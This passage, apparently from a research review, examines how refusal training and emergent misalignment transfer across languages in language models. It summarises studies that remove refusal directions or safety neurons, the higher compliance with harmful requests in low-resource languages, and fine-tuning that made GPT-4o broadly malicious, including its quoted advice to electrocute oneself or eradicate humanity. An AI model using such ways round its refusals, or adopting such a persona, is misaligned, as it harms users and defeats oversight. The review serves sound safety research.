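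Marinov and colleagues similarly expect a safety filter developed in English to carry over partly to Spanish or Portuguese, and less well to more distant languages. They inferred this from the geometry and did not train models to test it. All eight languages they studied use the Latin alphabet, and output embeddings may not reflect the middle layers, where languages share the most. Adding a language direction to the models' internal states shifted the odds of the next word as expected, but gave little control over the text the models went on to write.

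*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) measured how well examples in one language teach a model a task in another. Similarity between the model's hidden states for the two languages predicted this transfer substantially better than linguistic similarity did. The experiments involved no training, but the result suggests that a model's representations are a better guide than language families to how training in one language will affect others.

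### Why training may favour a general change

English training data usually do not specify what a model should do in French. A model trained on polite English text could learn to be polite in general or only in English, and both would fit the data. Which one it learns depends on which change to the model is easier to reach through training.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice between narrow and general behaviour across topics in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes become harmful in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experts failed to predict this effect in a pre-registered survey.

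Soligo and colleagues found that a model could also learn to be harmful only within the narrow topic, but they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Such penalties typically keep a model's predictions close to its original ones. The researchers compared the directions they found for the narrow and general versions of the behaviour. The general direction achieved a lower loss, was more robust to small disturbances and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining.

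Their evidence concerns topics, so applying it to languages is an inference, though the toy example gives it some support. With the large shared part, training can raise the score in A by 2 by adding either 1 to the shared weight or 2 to the weight for A's language part. The general change is smaller and so easier to reach. With the small shared part, the same increase takes 2 on the shared weight or 1 on the weight for A's language part, so the change confined to A is easier. If real models behave similarly, training should favour general behaviour in languages that share most of their representation, and narrower behaviour in those that share little.

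A model can almost always tell English from Korean, whereas the boundary between medical and financial advice can be vague. The model's hidden states contain a strong language feature, which could make a behaviour limited to one language easier to learn than one limited to a topic. Researchers could test this by repeating Soligo and colleagues' comparison with languages. They would train one model on harmful English examples alone and another on the same examples with a penalty for any change in its Korean answers, then compare the loss and stability of the two solutions.

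## How far refusal and other safety training carries across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. The gradient account predicts that refusal will carry over to another language to the extent that the model uses the same components for both languages. Interventions inside trained models suggest that they use much of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, yet many models answer harmful requests in Yoruba or Tajik that they refuse in English.

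### A refusal direction that works across languages

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses an English request. Researchers estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction estimated in one language controls refusal in others. They translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and measured how often three models complied. The table gives the rates for six of the languages.

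| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Removing the English refusal direction from the hidden states greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language where the models normally refused. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, raising compliance to about 90% or more. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 refused every harmful request in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell by about half, to 28%.

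These interventions are strong evidence that one direction plays the same causal role in many languages. They do not show that the models detect harmful requests equally well in each language, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel. They attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English, which they measured with a silhouette score. The score is close to 1 for two tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. But Llama refused nearly all the harmful requests in German and few of those in Yoruba, so this measure of separation cannot explain the difference between the two languages.

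#### Where the direction stops working

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic). The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after Ivanova removed a direction estimated from each language.

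| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so compliance there had little room to rise. To allow for this, Ivanova calculated the share of the original refusals that disappeared:

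effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction in Tajik, this is (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or 0.89. So even in Tajik, where the model rarely refuses, most of its refusals depend on the English direction. Removing the Bashkir direction has an effect of only 0.01 in English, and in Bashkir it made the model refuse more.

Ivanova concludes that a refusal direction works in other languages only if it comes from a language in which refusal is at least partly established. The results support this more clearly for Bashkir than for Tajik. By the same formula, removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English.

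The failure may be partly due to a poor estimate of the Bashkir refusal direction, since a model that hardly ever refuses in Bashkir gives few examples for calculating one. The Bashkir direction also resembled the English one most at around layers 35 to 40, whereas Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30. The test covered one model, and the people who checked the machine translations knew Russian, Turkish and Persian but were not native speakers of the three languages.

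Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The shared mechanism can therefore produce refusals in languages where the model rarely refuses on its own, but less reliably.

### Safety neurons that languages share

*Who Transfers Safety?* looked for the components behind refusal at a finer scale. The researchers studied neurons in the attention part of the model, defining a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They measured how much the model's output changed when each neuron was removed, using 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. A language's safety neurons were those among the most influential 3% in their layer for the harmful requests but not for the ordinary ones. A neuron counted as shared if it was a safety neuron in English and in the other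 language.

The researchers then switched neurons off and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils. Switching off each language's safety neurons raised the average rate from 16% to 41% in Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 67% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

Switching off only the shared neurons had a smaller effect. Outside English, the rate rose from 18% to 28% in Qwen and from 34% to 41% in Llama, while random neurons again made almost no difference. The paper describes other languages as relying strictly on the neurons they share with English. These increases show that the shared neurons matter, but they are too small to support that claim.

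To strengthen refusal, the team trained only the English safety neurons, which make up less than 0.6% of the model's parameters. They used the 802 harmful requests and refusals, in English and in translation, as training data. The table compares attack success rates on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Part of the model trained | Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
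|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English safety neurons | English only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Random neurons | English and translations | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Whole model | English and translations | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| English safety neurons | English and translations | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

Training the safety neurons gave the lowest rates and left general ability almost unchanged, whereas training the whole of Gemma reduced its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 79% to 13%. But much of the improvement came from the translated examples, since training random neurons on them produced more than 60% of it in Gemma and Llama. Training on English examples alone gave erratic results and made Gemma less safe.

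Testing on held-out languages gives better evidence of transfer. When the researchers left Bengali out of Llama's refusal training data, attack success in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of requests and from 73% to 15% on another. Refusal training in several languages can therefore greatly improve refusal in a language it did not include.

### Training in one language and testing in others

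Before these studies, researchers had tried reusing human feedback across languages. Developers often train a reward model to score answers as human raters would, then use its scores to improve a chat model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested this on summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three.

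Human judges preferred the improved answers to the originals in up to about 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may score certain words in its own language too highly, and a chat model writing in that language can then learn to overuse them. Their experiments tested answer quality, not refusal, but they showed that a standard learned in one language can carry over to another.

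Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal training directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusal, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers in different combinations of 12 European languages. The table gives average attack success rates for 1,400 test requests per language. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

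| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English training alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough. Their 70B result supports this, but in the 8B model, English training worked better in the lower-resource languages than training on all 12 languages, even though it used only a twelfth as many examples.

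Llama 3.1 had also learned to refuse before other developers disabled this behaviour. The new training may have restored parts of an existing mechanism, which is probably easier than creating one. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet and have far more training text than Yoruba or Tajik, so the experiment is weak evidence about languages where transfer is hardest.

### How much refusal declines

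Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the decline in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Sinhala. Between the high- and low-resource groups, refusal fell from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma 2 9B.

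When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it refuses in English, there are several possible causes:

- the model does not understand the request;
- the model understands the request but does not recognise it as harmful;
- the hidden states mark the request as harmful, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal;
- the translation has changed the request, so that the two versions no longer ask for the same thing.

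Each of these causes calls for a different remedy. More refusal examples will not help much if the model cannot read the language, and no training will correct a faulty test. A refusal rate alone cannot show which cause is responsible, and it depends on both the safety of the model and the difficulty of the requests.

### An item-response study of 61 configurations

Zhang, Patel and colleagues separated some of these influences with item response theory in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). Educational testers use this method to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The study treated language models as the pupils and harmful requests as the questions.

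The team used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several settings for output randomness, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe and agreed with human raters on 93% to 97% of a sample.

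Zhang and colleagues then fitted the equation

probability of a safe response = σ(α [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols stand for:

- θ, the model's general level of safety;
- δ, how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English;
- β, how difficult the request is to handle safely in English;
- γ, how much harder requests are in this language in general;
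- τ, how much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond the general effect;
- α, how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1 and α = 1. The probability of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If the Swahili values are δ = 0, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, it falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A plain success rate would show the fall, but not that most of it came from this particular request.

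#### Models that were less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the rate of harmful answers was highest in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations are less varied evidence than 22 different models would be, because many configurations are the same model at different settings. When the researchers used one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English. The result was similar in a second dataset, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, although more of these were GPT models and fewer were Grok models.

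One possible reason is that the requests in MultiJail were originally written in English, so they may work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the pattern also appeared in the second dataset. But that dataset relied on translation too, so it does not fully rule out an advantage for the original wording. The companies may also have balanced helpfulness and caution differently, which would explain why the pattern follows model families.

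Low-resource languages still had more requests that were unusually difficult. In Javanese, a request's extra difficulty exceeded the language's general effect for 44% of the requests tested, excluding 40 used to anchor the scale. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages when researchers repeated a request, so testing each request only once can be misleading.

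The models' results also fit the idea of a shared refusal mechanism because a model that refused one type of harmful request usually refused others. A factor analysis found one dominant factor, more than seven times as strong as the next in the first dataset but only about three times as strong in the second. These correlations in behaviour are between kinds of harm, not between languages, and they cannot show that the same internal components are responsible.

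### Requests the model does not understand

A model may appear safer than it is because it cannot follow a harmful request well enough to give a useful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found this in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages.

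The rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in those languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, while failures to produce a proper answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In models with 27 billion parameters or more and in closed commercial models, refusal was the most common kind of safe response in every language, and failed answers were much rarer.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the same problem could explain Grok's better results outside English. They used another model to flag responses suggesting that Grok had not understood, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the question. It flagged 2.2% of responses. Excluding these raised the rate of harmful answers in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English.

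The audit counted any answer that engaged with the content as genuine, so it could have missed partial misunderstandings. But the difference between Grok's English and Javanese results is much larger than the number of obvious failures, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Recognised as harmful but not refused

To test whether models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. They used this direction to score each request from its hidden state. They calculated the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

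The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A model could separate harmful from harmless requests and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose it refuses when the score exceeds 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

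| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 8 | above 0.99 | 99.9% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 16% |

The direction separates harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but most of the harmful ones do not reach the threshold for refusal. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for Yoruba would make the model refuse 93% of the harmful requests and 7% of the harmless ones.

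Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states. This restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though they had to add more of it than in high-resource ones. They also trained a small classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it, and adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. With this intervention, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points across the three models.

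The results are good evidence that models often encode information about harm without acting on it. But the models still did not refuse some requests after the researchers added the direction. Separation was also weaker in some languages than in others, which is a difference in representation, even though the paper's title attributes the failures to action, not representation.

### Literal and localised requests in African languages

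Most multilingual safety tests use direct translations of English requests, which may not resemble what speakers would write. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers made the first version by correcting machine translations, and the second by rewriting those translations to fit local culture and usage while keeping the harmful intent.

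The researchers calculated how much of the English refusal direction each language retained. For a given layer, let r be the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in English, and q the same difference in another language. Then

retained share = (r · q) / (r · r)

The retained share is a language's gap between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction, as a percentage of the English gap. In the Yoruba example above, the gap is 3 and the English gap is 6, so the retained share would be 50%. The table gives the actual results at layer 16, with the literal version first and the localised version second.

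| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
| Llama | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Localising a request had a much smaller effect than changing the language or the model, and the effect varied in direction. Cultural wording is therefore not the main reason for the weak signal in this test.

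A negative share means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harm remained readable in Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues estimated their direction from ten languages combined and chose the layer where removing it most reduced refusal, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone and reported a fixed layer. The two groups also used different requests. Aziz and colleagues' direction is the better guide to refusal because only they tested their direction's effect on the models' answers.

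Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but do not connect them to refusal. As evidence, they subtracted the model's average state on harmless requests from its state on the literal and localised versions of harmful ones, and found that the two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. However, subtracting the same average from both can make the differences similar even if the model understands neither version well. For example, both would reflect any general difference in length or topic between the harmful and harmless sets.

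The models' answers suggest a mixture of causes. Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili, which is consistent with it understanding the request but failing to refuse. In Twi, AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen for African languages, copied prompts and inserted Bible verses. Amharic answers often contained corrupted text, possibly because the tokenizer splits Amharic words into many fragments. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was about 1% for both versions of the requests, but this measure can miss refusals worded differently and is unreliable when the model can barely write the language.

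### Faulty translations and unfamiliar concepts

Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. Of 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible. One English request was about how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali version was about how to warm it up. The judge rated only 43% of the responses to the Bengali version as safe. A model may therefore seem to have failed a safety test when it has answered a harmless question.

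Translation errors strongly affected individual requests but had little effect overall. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a request in a particular language. Correcting the worst translations would make comparisons of individual requests more reliable, but most of the differences between languages would remain.

Some requests remained unusually difficult even when perfectly translated. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for someone's Social Security number, which is specific to the United States. In 5 of the 12, the translation also seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone, despite having the same meaning. The largest differences between languages tended to be in requests about theft, weapons and other physical crimes, while requests about discrimination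 varied less. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones, which could make some kinds of harm harder to recognise outside English.

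## How unwanted behaviour spreads between languages

Refusal training in English carries over to other languages unevenly, and training that makes a model less safe can carry over too. Harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken a model's refusals in others. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful English examples may give malicious answers to unrelated questions in Turkish, and even training on harmless Hindi text may make a model less safe in English.

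### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

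Control experiments showed that training on code was not the cause. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

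A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is more than a loss of learned refusals. The OpenAI team also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model received only a score for each of its own answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests the training drew on something the model already represented.

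### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. Its dictionary had 2.1 million features.
2. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly.
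3. They added the features' directions to the original model's hidden states, and subtracted them in the misaligned models. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment and examined the texts that activated them.

Several of the ten features corresponded to personas, or kinds of character. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, active in every misaligned model the team examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a persona, such as "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", in their written reasoning.

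On this account, a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people. Bad advice is what a malicious character would write, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate such a character, including when it answers other questions. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that models learn the general version of a harmful behaviour more easily than the narrow one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of the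 hidden states before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes that part more likely to be a cause of the misalignment than a by-product.

If the same persona features are active in English and Portuguese, English training that strengthens them should also change Portuguese answers. *Personality Vector* (2025) provides some evidence that personas carry over between languages. It fine-tuned models on English dialogue to change their personality, then merged the weight changes into a Korean and a Chinese model. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction.

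However, a model can represent the same persona differently in different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) estimated the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal assistant behaviour from role-playing in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, and averaged 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.58 for low-resource ones. Two independent estimates for Swahili had a similarity of 0.89, so noise is unlikely to explain its low similarity to English.

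These differences had some effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from its assistant persona while it answered harmful requests in nine languages. Directions from the language of the request raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English direction did. That difference is small, but the overall effect of the push was also modest, raising the rate from 51.1% to 57.7% at one of the stronger settings. If harmful personas vary between languages in the same way, emergent misalignment should spread from English to other languages, but less to those with little training text.

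### English training tested in eight languages

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by da Matta, Adesina and colleagues, tests how unwanted behaviour spreads between languages. The team fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Cohere's family of 3.35-billion-parameter models, on harmful English text, then looked for misalignment in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Hindi, Marathi and Urdu make a useful comparison because Hindi shares its script with Marathi but is much closer to Urdu as a spoken language.

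Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to differing degrees, though the paper's abstract gives no misalignment rates for individual languages. The researchers found signs of a shared misalignment direction in the hidden states. Transfer was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with this direction, as the gradient account would predict. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, reporting that such directions "may generalize between languages" and that the strength of transfer varied significantly between language pairs.

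How much the overlap explains depends on what the direction represents. Researchers usually estimate a misalignment direction the same way as a refusal direction, but from misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 such pairs of answers and warns that the result may also encode differences in content or style. If the misaligned answers are shorter and blunter, for instance, the direction will partly represent that style, and languages could overlap with it for reasons unrelated to harm. The amount of training text is another possible explanation, as it was in Li and colleagues' detoxification study. Seven languages besides English are too few to separate these influences. With seven, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

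This direct evidence comes from one small model family, Tiny Aya, which is unusual because Cohere designed it to perform evenly across more than 70 languages. Cohere Labs Community's *Inside Tiny Aya* reports that about 76% of the features were active across languages. A model trained mostly on English might share fewer features across languages and transfer less behaviour between them. The analysis also found nearly identical features in the family's four variants, so agreement between variants would not be independent replication.

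Emergent misalignment does not require English answers in the training data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) took 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, translated the answers into German, and left the questions in English. It used this data to train models to be misaligned and to answer in German. However, the paper aimed to pass on the style without the misalignment, and it did not compare how far the misalignment spread in each language.

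### Harmless training data in nine languages

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, examined how this depends on language. They generated 1,000 ordinary English requests with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, on one language at a time. They then gave each fine-tuned model the same 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language.

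The table shows the share of harmful requests with which the smallest model in each family complied, before and after training.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same |
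| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training Gemma and Llama on harmless Hindi or Portuguese data made them comply with harmful English requests more than training on harmless English data did. After the Hindi training, Llama complied with harmful requests more often in English but less often in Hindi, so nobody could have predicted the result in one language from a test in the other.

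Training the larger Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A developer who tested it only in English would have concluded that it had become safer.

Hawkins and colleagues also report that training and testing in a language other than English usually changed compliance by a larger factor than doing both in English, partly because the starting rates were lower. In Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese training multiplied compliance by 3.4 in Portuguese and 2.4 in English, but the increase was about 42 percentage points in both.

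Some of the differences may come from the translations. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training data to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. The researchers also translated the models' answers back into English before an automatic judge assessed them, and only 74% of these translations were accurate for Irish and Tagalog. For Hindi and Portuguese, the figures were 99% and 94%, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the results in the table.

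The experiment shows that harmless training in one language can change refusal in English. It does not show whether English training changes refusal in Hindi, because the models trained on English were tested only in English. It also measures refusal of harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment concerns malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model could refuse every harmful request and still give dangerous advice about treating a headache.

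#### Why a smaller shift can have a larger effect

Hawkins and colleagues expected changes in the hidden states to help explain these results. For each model, they calculated the average difference between the states for 44 harmful and 44 harmless English requests, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it:

shift = difference after fine-tuning − difference before fine-tuning

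English training produced the largest shifts in five of the six models, but it often changed compliance rates the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts went with more refusals, and larger shifts went with compliance rates closer to the original.

The direction of a shift may matter more than its size. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 1), and later layers use only the first number to decide whether to refuse. If English training changes the difference to (2, 4), the shift has a length of 3 but no effect on refusal. If Hindi training changes it to (0.5, 1), the shift is half as long but removes three-quarters of the signal for refusal.

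Hawkins and colleagues suggest that small shifts leave a model in an uncertain state, which Llama resolves by complying and the larger Gemma and Qwen models by refusing. This describes the pattern more than it explains it. They also measured the shifts after reducing them to two dimensions, which captured 65% to 78% of the variation. The discarded variation could include the part that controls refusal, much as the GMM measure of sharing discarded the information about language. A stronger test would be to change the hidden states along each shift and see whether refusal changes.

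### How superficial properties of the data matter

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and tested it by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. Safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect.

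The cure depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden changes in the direction of the weight updates did not reliably coincide with the onset of misalignment, although earlier work had linked the two.

The paper's results cast more doubt on how easily misalignment can be reversed than on whether it occurs, despite the paper's title. They are a reason to be cautious about the OpenAI team's finding that about 200 harmless examples restored alignment. The evidence from weight updates is weaker because it is correlational and does not test what happens when researchers change the internal states that control misalignment.

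Differences in text length can confound comparisons between training languages. A translation rarely has the same length as the original, and tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens. If training on Hindi advice produced less misalignment than training on English advice, the number of tokens per answer could be the reason. The Tiny Aya study avoids this problem by training only in English, so differences between its test languages cannot come from differences in the training data. The comparison of harmless data in nine languages is more susceptible to it.

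Even harmless training data can make a model appear misaligned. In *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), Hao and Andrews report that Qwen3-4B counted as misaligned under the usual evaluation after training on several ordinary datasets. Studies of transfer therefore need a control model that is trained on harmless answers to the same questions and tested in every language the study uses. Without one, a rise in misaligned answers in Urdu could come from English fine-tuning in general rather than from the harmful training data.

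### One rate or eight behaviours

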